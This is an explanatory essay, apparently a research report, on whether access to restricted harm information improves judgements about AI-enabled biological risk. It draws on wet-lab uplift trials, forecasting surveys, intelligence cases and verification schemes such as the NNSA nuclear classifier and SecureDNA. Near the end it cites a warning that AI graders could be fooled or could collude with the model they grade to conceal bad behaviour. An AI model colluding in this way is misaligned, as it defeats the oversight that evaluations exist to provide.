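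The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how well written tests, which are much faster, predict practical success. A developer could then release a model after the written tests and strengthen its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This works only if the developer keeps control of the model, so it wouldn't work for models that people can download.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle than skilled staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of written questions, LAB-Bench. Adding a second AI model is also fairly cheap once a trial has its participants and laboratory. METR's post advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

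Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with models from 2026. The most recent human trial, which Reflection AI reported in November 2026, used only written plans. The company compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model, by asking novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but it said the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the result is weak evidence that the models don't help. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

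Tests without human participants are advancing faster. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that published papers tend to leave out. It describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and remaining weaknesses. These tasks are closer than textbook questions to the advice a struggling novice needs, but they don't involve a novice asking for that advice or acting on it.

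The evidence suggests that the 2025 trial underestimates how much current models would help. These models know more and no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back. The size of the underestimate is unknown because better plans would lead more people to reach the practical work, and nobody has tested how people perform at that stage with newer models.

### What harmless tasks leave out

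A study that pays volunteers to grow cells can't measure how many people want to commit mass murder. That number matters as much as the success rate. AI might change it too, if people who would once have given up start to believe they could succeed. Researchers have to look for evidence of intent in other sources, such as police cases or the history of terrorist groups.

The Active Site trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. Participants carried out the steps separately, and the researchers simplified some of them, so the trial didn't show whether anyone could complete a whole project. In other ways, participants had a harder time than an attacker would. They could work only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. It is therefore unclear whether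 the trial made success look easier or harder than it is.

Participants in the trial passed by producing a small amount of a harmless virus. An attack that killed large numbers of people would also require obtaining enough of a dangerous agent and spreading it. None of the trial's harmless tasks tested those skills, and a realistic test of them might be hazardous.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. One in ten obtains the necessary materials, one in twenty of those succeeds in the laboratory, and one in five of those goes on to cause mass harm. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2). If AI multiplied the laboratory success rate by 1.4, the expected number would rise to 0.14. If AI also doubled the chance of obtaining materials, it would rise to 0.28, but a laboratory trial would miss this second, larger effect.

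Trials with novices also can't measure how much AI helps experts, who may matter more. Imagine 1,000 novices with a 0.1% chance of success and 20 trained biologists with a 20% chance. On average, one novice and four biologists would succeed. If AI doubled the novices' chance, it would add one success. If it raised the biologists' chance by half, to 30%, it would add two, even though the uplift ratio was smaller.

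METR's post warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and the most worrying help might be with designing something new, which has no established standard of success. Assessors would need to understand a new design in detail to judge whether it would work. A harmless version of the problem would spare them some of that exposure, but somebody would still have to know the dangerous problem well enough to choose a harmless substitute.

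## Do people with more access judge risk better?

Researchers can ask people to predict in advance the results of trials that measure what novices can do on harmless tasks, then check whether those who know most about dangerous biology predict best. There have been too few attacks to provide many such checks.

### Forecasting the laboratory trial

In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, about its laboratory trial with novices. Before the results were in, the institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the trial's three core tasks with and without AI. Those surveyed were 30 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts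 Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most people were too optimistic about the novices, and the virologists were the most optimistic.

A fairly small misjudgement about each task could explain the virologists' error. If the three tasks were independent and equally hard, the virologists' estimate of 30% overall would mean that novices had about a 67% chance of succeeding at each one. The superforecasters' 8% would mean about 43%, and the actual 6.6% about 40%. The virologists may have stopped noticing skills that had become routine.

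The virologists did worse at predicting how many novices would succeed than at predicting how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The trial detected no benefit on this measure, so the virologists were arguably closer on relative uplift. (Group medians can't show what ratio any one person had in mind.)

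None of the tested differences between the groups was statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave a P value of 0.065 for the AI forecasts and 0.179 for the internet-only forecasts. Comparing the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave 0.239 and 0.727 respectively. The institute also ran a bootstrap check, which draws many random samples from the same answers to see whether a pattern holds. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest median forecasts, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists gave the highest. The order is therefore probably real, but a different set of respondents could have changed it.

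The accuracy scores offer a stronger hint. The institute scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the 15 most accurate people, the top fifth, were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If profession made no difference, a random group of 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the institute says its choice of the top fifth was arbitrary, and one trial is a narrow test of judgement.

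Studies in other fields have found smaller gaps. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports a search for every study that compared forecasters with domain experts. In the best one, on health questions, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

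The survey by Parry and colleagues provides some evidence about laboratory experience but little about exposure to detailed harm information, because they grouped people by profession and forecasting record, not by what they had read. A virologist may have spent 20 years on a harmless virus without thinking about weapons, while a biosecurity expert who has never grown a virus may have read many restricted threat assessments. The superforecasters also had less laboratory experience than the virologists and a proven talent for prediction. To separate the effects of these two differences, the institute would have needed virologists with good forecasting records.

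### Estimating the danger itself

The respondents also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, still a difference of about 70-fold.

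Learning the trial's results changed these estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that assumption, the median rose to 0.7%.

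A fivefold effect in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the estimated danger. That is reasonable, because an outbreak also depends on intent, materials and laboratory accidents, which a trial with novices doesn't measure.

In an earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked similar questions of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

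Most respondents in both groups thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts and the superforecasters made the same mistake. Laboratory skill would not have prevented it, because they needed to know how fast AI was improving.

Respondents in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would match specialists on a written test, and those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An expert who corrected for the first error by expecting more of AI in every setting would have made the second error worse.

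The 1.5% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the later trial survey, where the median risk estimate was still 0.3% even though AI had already matched the virologists. The surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so they are not strictly comparable. Some respondents may also have been counting on safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Still, people may be poor at predicting how a hypothetical result would change their beliefs.

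Disagreement was even larger in a forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. Participants normally wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Bridget Williams, who later worked on the trial survey, explains that the organisers put questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in separate surveys that asked only for numbers, because written reasons might create information hazards.

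The seven biological risk experts who completed the final survey gave a median chance of 1.01% that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, about 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%. The experts may have known about dangers the superforecasters had missed. But the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so these experts may also have been unusually worried before they learned any biology. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Limits on what participants could share may have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, but they also prevented each group from finding out why the other disagreed.

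### Analysts with secret information

Intelligence agencies provide a more direct test of access, because their analysts can read secret reports that outsiders can't. In 2010, American intelligence officials launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points to trade shares in possible events. If a share would be worth one point should the event happen, a price of 0.6 implies a chance of about 60%. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

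Over part of the same period, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid teams of outside researchers to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from universities and elsewhere, won. Between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, forecasters in the project and in the classified market answered 139 of the same questions. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the two sets of forecasts and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

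Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, explain that the winning forecasts in the comparison by Goldstein's team came from a mixture of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. Journalists and researchers have often wrongly described the result as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts by 30%. A newspaper column had already reported an advantage of about 30% in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know where that figure came from.

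The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a market, while the volunteers stated probabilities that were combined by a formula. The formula gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team picked it as the best of several after seeing the results, although other formulas did almost as well.

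Technicalities and colleagues argue that the formula accounts for part of the advantage. The project's own prediction market performed about as well as the classified one, while a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts quotes the project as putting its lead over the classified market at 25 or 30 percent, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. If both markets trailed the best forecasts by similar margins, they were probably about equally accurate.

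The comparison between the two markets is the fairest test of secret access, and it suggests that access made little difference. The secrets may still have been useful, because analysts could choose which questions to answer, including ones outside their expertise. A commenter on the critique, who had co-written a paper about forecasting in government, pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun. Nobody outside government knows how often participants had relevant secret information, or whether they looked at it.

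The questions also favoured outsiders because they concerned events whose outcomes researchers could score within months, often from news reports, and journalists usually cover such events beforehand too. By contrast, there may be no public evidence at all about whether a certain group has obtained a certain pathogen. The comparison is therefore most useful to the health ministry's analyst for forecasting political events and least useful for establishing hidden technical facts.

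### Before and after reading a secret report

A smaller study, Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), compared analysts' forecasts before and after they read restricted analysis. The 99 forecast questions came from 41 intelligence reports by some of the government's leading specialists on each topic. Five other experienced analysts gave their own forecasts, read the reports, estimated the probability each report implied, and then forecast again.

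The second forecast was more accurate than the first in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers became more accurate in 72 of the 153 cases where they moved towards the report's apparent conclusion, and in 32 of the 37 where they moved away from it. Stastny and Lehner suggest that readers learned something from the reports' account of causes even when the conclusions were wrong. This evidence is tentative because it rests on only 37 cases, but it supports giving decision-makers the reasoning as well as the final number.

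Stastny and Lehner mainly claimed that the classified market had forecast more accurately than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the probabilities readers attributed to the reports depended heavily on their own opinions. He also reanalysed the data using Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.09 (0.3²).

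| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers before they saw the report | 0.194 |
| Readers after they saw the report | 0.150 |

On this measure, the readers' error fell by more than a fifth. Reading may have helped more than the count of better and worse forecasts suggests, if the forecasts that improved tended to change more than those that got worse. But by then the readers had also thought about each question for longer and considered recent events, and Stastny and Lehner had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without a report. All five readers had security clearances from the start, so the study can't show what an outsider would have gained.

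### The Iraqi mobile laboratories

Secret details can also make people confident in something false. Around 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected to Germany told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. American officials knew him as Curveball. The Germans kept control of him and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

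Analysts found his technical descriptions detailed and plausible, but that could show only that such laboratories were possible, because a chemical engineer can invent a workable design. Suppose 90% of engineers' true accounts and 70% of their invented ones would seem technically sound. An analyst who was 50% confident that his account was true should become only about 56% confident after finding it sound.

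Recognizing the warnings required no knowledge of biology. A US official who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, an explanation that could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against the claim.

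Other sources appeared to confirm the story, but one was a known fabricator whose report kept circulating after officials had warned about him. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if nobody has checked each one.

In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations as part of the case for war. The German officer in charge of Curveball later said his service had always told the Americans the claims were unproven. Those doubts had not reached Powell. He said the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, had personally assured him the intelligence was "solid", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

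After the invasion, inspectors found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. Two captured trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reports a fabrication. Vogel (2008), in *‘Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death’*, attributes the flawed assessments partly to the analysts' assumptions about the future and partly to how they presented the evidence. Powell had shown the UN drawings of the laboratories, which made their existence seem more certain than it was.

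Even the government commission that later investigated gave a misleading technical detail. It reported that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked. According to Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that there had only ever been drawings, not a replica. A working replica would in any case have shown that the design was feasible, not that Iraq had used it.

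The case is a warning to the ministry's analyst about what to ask for when she gets access. A fuller description of an alleged weapon would be less useful than knowing who supplied the description, who has questioned that person and what evidence contradicts the story. Much of that information would not help anyone make a weapon, though it might endanger a source.

### Ellsberg's warning

Access may also change how people listen to everyone else. In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was working at RAND and had held several special clearances. He told Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, what to expect from receiving perhaps 15 or 20 clearances above top secret. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* reprints the conversation from Ellsberg's memoir.

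Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects without knowing the secrets. After about two weeks he would forget what it was like not to know them and would start to think of other people as fools. It would take him two or three years to learn how often secret information is incomplete or wrong. By then he would find it very hard to learn from people without the same clearances, and eventually he would stop listening to them, because he would keep wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?"

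Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. His account is one man's experience and doesn't show how common the problem was, but experiments support part of it. Three studies in *The Secrecy Heuristic* found that people overrate secret information because they infer quality from secrecy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign politicians. In another, they rated government documents more highly when they were secret. The studies don't show that reading secrets makes people ignore outsiders.

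A former military intelligence officer points out on the TaoSecurity blog that a classification marking is meant to keep a document from adversaries and does not indicate whether its contents are true. The same applies to restricted files about AI and biology. A developer may restrict a document because it would help an attacker, because it would embarrass the company, or because nobody has reviewed it yet.

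Specialists can also ignore useful judgements from people who do have clearances. An interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the classified prediction market. Fifteen of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. This may be because a market gives no extra weight to rank, which can threaten people who have built careers on their reputation as experts.

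The analyst can partly protect herself by writing down her estimate and reasons before she opens a restricted file, as Stastny and Lehner's readers did with their forecasts. Afterwards she can record how much her estimate changed and which fact changed it. If she can't name one, she may have been responding to the file's secrecy. She can also show her original reasoning to outsiders, who can criticise it without seeing the file.

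### Which questions need the detail?

Access should help most when a question depends on a specific hidden fact. Someone judging whether a model's instructions would work needs to know the correct method or have an answer key from someone who does. Similarly, recognising a dangerous DNA order requires the relevant sequence, which forecasting skill can't replace.

Records of novices' attempts seem more useful than a written method or long experience for estimating how often novices fail at a step. The virologists misjudged the novices more than the superforecasters did, even though they knew far more about the work.

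Detail seems to matter less for estimating the overall chance of an attack or predicting a political event. Those estimates combine many uncertain factors, and a technical secret may settle only one of them. However, a reliable report that a group has acquired a pathogen should change an estimate a great deal. Predicting when AI will reach a certain level of skill depends on knowledge of AI models that virologists and intelligence analysts may not have.

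The evidence for all this is thin. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American intelligence agencies don't systematically check how accurate their estimates turn out to be. Nobody appears to have published a study that randomly gave some people detailed harm information and compared their judgement of AI risk with other people's.

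Such a study could begin with people who already have permission to read the material. All of them would forecast the results of a coming laboratory trial. Half would then spend a day reading restricted files while the other half spent a day reading public sources, and everyone would forecast again. If the group included both virologists and superforecasters, the results would help separate the effects of laboratory experience, forecasting skill and exposure. An easier first step would be to ask respondents in the next forecasting survey how much restricted material they had read. Their answers would show whether the people with the most access were the most accurate, but couldn't prove that reading the material had made their forecasts better or worse.

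## Can a few people look on behalf of everyone else?

In delegated review, a few trusted people examine the restricted details and report their conclusions to everyone else. For example, a health ministry analyst may not need to open a restricted file if someone she trusts has read it and can tell her what follows from it. This limits how many people could leak the details, but also how many could spot a mistake.

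If only a few people see the detailed harm information, everyone else has to decide whether to believe them without seeing their reasons. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons for decades, and AI companies now face it too.

### A filter built without the secrets

Building safeguards looked like one of the jobs that most needs exposure, because a filter has to recognise whatever it blocks. Anthropic avoided part of that exposure by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two divided the work.

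NNSA staff spent a year questioning Claude models in a secure environment to see what the models might reveal. They drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The staff could not tell Anthropic everything they knew, but they wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic's teams used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

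Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to protect its classified information and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organizations repeated the process.

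In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures fit together only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. With exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (about 219) | 208 | 11 |
| Harmless prompts (about 81) | 0 | 81 |

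The absence of false alarms in 81 tries offers only limited reassurance, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of the same result. Real conversations are also overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so someone would have to sort through more than ten false alarms for each harmful conversation caught.

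Anthropic was already running the classifier on a share of real traffic when it announced the project in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing those events. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. That is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of the testers' prompts the classifier missed.

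The test measured how closely the classifier followed NNSA's list. It couldn't reveal a gap in the list, because the test prompts were based on examples from the same agency. Only someone who knows the secrets can judge whether the indicators cover the conversations that matter, so the public has to trust NNSA on this. The project does show that engineers can build a working filter from a description of what to look for, without being told the secrets.

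### Two inspectors in Libya

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors typically come from more than 100 countries that have no nuclear weapons, and showing them all a bomb design would spread the knowledge the agency exists to contain. The agency also has no formal security clearance system for its staff.

The problem became urgent in December 2003, when Libya disclosed that it had drawings and instructions, supplied from Pakistan, for a nuclear device. The agency's member states agreed that two inspectors, one French and one American, could see them. Both were trained weapon engineers with clearance from their own governments. The American, Robert Kelley, describes this in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023).

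The two engineers had one day with the drawings before they went to secure stores in the United States and Britain. The IAEA did not want to keep the drawings because it had no procedures for protecting them. Its spokesman told reporters only that inspectors had seen the drawings and sealed them, and that they were secure, according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*. The engineers could add their conclusions that the drawings showed an arrangement of parts consistent with a nuclear weapon, and that the agency was in no position to determine whether it would work. Their security obligations forbade them to confirm or deny that the drawings were accurate.

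A reader of that conclusion learns almost nothing about the design. The inspectors used the drawings to work out which equipment and facilities Libya would need to build the device, then went looking for them. Over about 30 person-days of fieldwork, they visited around 20 sites, including universities and missile factories, and found that Libya's claim not to have started on a weapon was largely true. An inspector who hadn't seen the drawings could have visited the same sites but would have had less idea what to look for. The public could understand the result, a list of places visited and what was missing from them, without knowing the design.

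The same division of labour had worked in South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Many inspectors spent hundreds of days accounting for uranium, while Kelley, the only vetted weapon engineer the agency employed, investigated the weapons.

His account also shows how fragile such arrangements are. The IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, they were shredded. Most of what the inspectors learned now exists only in the memories of retired people. In Iraq, where a much larger operation ran from 1991, some inspectors showed classified documents to Iraqi officials to speed things up. The full Iraqi declaration of its nuclear work went only to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council because parts of it could have helped others build a bomb. A US Army office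 nevertheless later posted sensitive sections on a public website.

Careful review may also fail to persuade. In early 2003 the nuclear inspectors in Iraq found no sign that the country had revived its weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed virtually everything the inspectors had concluded. Kelley was one of those inspectors for years and has a reputation to defend, but the American findings support him on this point.

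The agency had tried to protect its credibility by mixing nationalities. In 1991 the United States offered a team of several hundred nuclear specialists, but nobody deployed it, partly because an all-American team would not have looked independent. Yet only people from the five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons can be cleared to see weapon designs, so most of the world must rely on experts from the countries with the most to hide.

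### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA looked for a way to let ordinary inspectors verify material from dismantled nuclear weapons. Their engineers built "information barriers", machines that take a sensitive measurement and display only a green or red light. The weapon's owner worries that such a machine might leak the measurement, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light. Although the three parties declared the project a success, they never put the system into use.

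A different approach avoids taking the sensitive measurement at all. It uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and for each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket already held 4,812, Bob counts 4,842 in both. He knows the bags were equal, but he can't work out the 30 because he never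 saw the 4,812. Alice could cheat by preparing one uneven pair, but Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten.

For a warhead, the marbles become tiny bubbles that form when neutrons hit a detector. Suppose 1,000 bubbles would form in one detector if nothing blocked the beam, and a genuine reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300. The owner secretly prepares the detector with 700 bubbles. When the inspector places a second genuine warhead in the beam, it adds 300, bringing the total to 1,000. The owner prepares every other detector in the same way, so the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about what is inside the warhead.

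The owner might try to pass off a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles by preparing its detector with 600. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. If she swaps them, the reference warhead will show 900 bubbles (300 + 600) and the fake 1,100 (400 + 700). She has an even chance of catching the owner in each round, so a cheat would escape five rounds about 3% of the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

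In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried this on blocks of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. They could confirm that a pattern of blocks matched the reference, and detect patterns that differed significantly, without learning the layout of the matching one. They also calculated the chance of cheating going undetected with ten objects, one of them the reference, when a mismatched object has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A cheating owner would escape a single round 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). If the rounds were independent, the chance of escaping two would be below 4%.

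Metal blocks are very different from warheads. A fake leaves a visible pattern on the detectors, which Philippe and colleagues think could deter owners from cheating. The more serious limitation is that the method only shows whether two objects match. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every measurement of this kind depends on the reference being genuine. If the owner supplies a fake reference and nine identical fakes, all ten will pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose the reference themselves from missiles in service, so the method would still depend on trust in something other than the mathematics.

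### Screening DNA against a hidden list

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem, because they need to recognise dangerous sequences that governments and scientists don't want to publish. According to MIT Media Lab, ordinary screening has a weakness if the list of hazards is public, because adding a newly discovered threat also reveals it to attackers. Customers such as drug companies may also want to keep their orders private.

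SecureDNA is a system for comparing the two without showing either. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) sets out how it works, and in simplified form the steps are these:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, all the same length.
2. It disguises each piece and sends it to a separate computer, the key server.
3. The key server scrambles the disguised piece with a secret key and sends it back.
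4. The company's software removes its own disguise, which leaves the piece scrambled by the key alone.
5. It sends the scrambled piece to a database of hazardous pieces that the same key has scrambled, and the database reports any match.

Ordinary arithmetic gives a feel for the middle steps. Let the piece be the number 5. The company disguises it by cubing it, which gives 125. The key server, whose secret key is "square it", returns 15,625. The company takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5 squared. It has the scrambled value without learning the key, and the key server never saw the 5. (With numbers this small, anyone could guess the key. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards.)

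An attacker could still probe the list by submitting guesses and watching for matches. The key server therefore won't scramble more pieces of DNA than anyone could plausibly be making. The protection depends on good engineering as well as mathematics, and an outside audit, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found security weaknesses.

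Officials could answer the complaint that the government gives DNA screeners an incomplete list by adding the missing sequences in encrypted form, so that no company would learn what they were. But the companies couldn't tell whether officials had done so, or whether the specialists who compiled the list had left something out. Encryption lets people benefit from the specialists' judgement without being allowed to see the list, but it also passes on the specialists' mistakes.

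### A sealed room inside a computer

Someone testing an AI model for dangerous knowledge doesn't want the company that made it to see the questions, because they may be hazardous and the company could train the model to do well on them. The company doesn't want to hand over the model, because it may have been expensive to build and could do harm without its safeguards.

A secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them, might protect both. The two sides first each inspect and agree on a short program that will give the model the questions and mark its answers. They load it into the enclave, where the processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, the company sends in its model and the tester sends in the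 questions and answer key, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program runs the test, releases a score such as "122 out of 200" and erases the rest.

The company learns how its model did but not what the questions were, and the tester never holds the model. The enclave can also record a fingerprint of the model, which would let the tester check later that the company had released the same one. All this assumes that the chip works as the manufacturer promises, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The output can also leak information, since the company would learn much more about what the tester thought was important from a score for every question than from one total.

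A more basic problem with an enclave is that nobody reads the answers. If it released only one number, it would have hidden the bad plans that Rodriguez and colleagues found by reading novices' chats and notebooks. An enclave is a poor fit for a new test, though it suits a mature one whose questions specialists have already debated.

### Letting AI read the answers

Grading is simple when every question has a fixed answer, but long written replies have to be read. AI companies increasingly use other AI models for this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in evaluations, with human review as an additional check.

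Screening answers with a grader can greatly reduce exposure. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to a set of biology questions, and 200 contain something dangerous. A grader that catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others will pass 288 to a human specialist, who can skip the remaining 9,712. Ten of those are dangerous. If the specialist also reads 300 of the skipped answers at random, she has only about a 27% chance of finding any of the ten. A small random check is therefore a poor way to find out what a grader misses. She would do better to write some dangerous answers herself, or take them from earlier tests, and see how many the grader catches. This exposes her to the material again, but one specialist can do it once for a grader that marks millions of answers.

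An AI grader also tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired human marker may overlook one bad answer in twenty, roughly at random, whereas a model that fails to recognise a certain kind of hazard will miss it every time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that models used as graders can be fooled or systematically biased, and might even cooperate with the model they are marking to conceal bad behaviour. Using a grader from a different developer should reduce that risk, although models that learned from similar text may share blind spots.

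The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a model that learned nothing about hazardous biology could hardly distinguish a working method from a plausible mistake. A competent grader must therefore contain the dangerous material, so a company that wants to spare its staff from reading it must keep and guard such a model.

### The bird-flu reversal

None of these devices would have helped American advisers much in 2011, when they had to advise on whether to publish two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study how flu might spread among people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers before publication.

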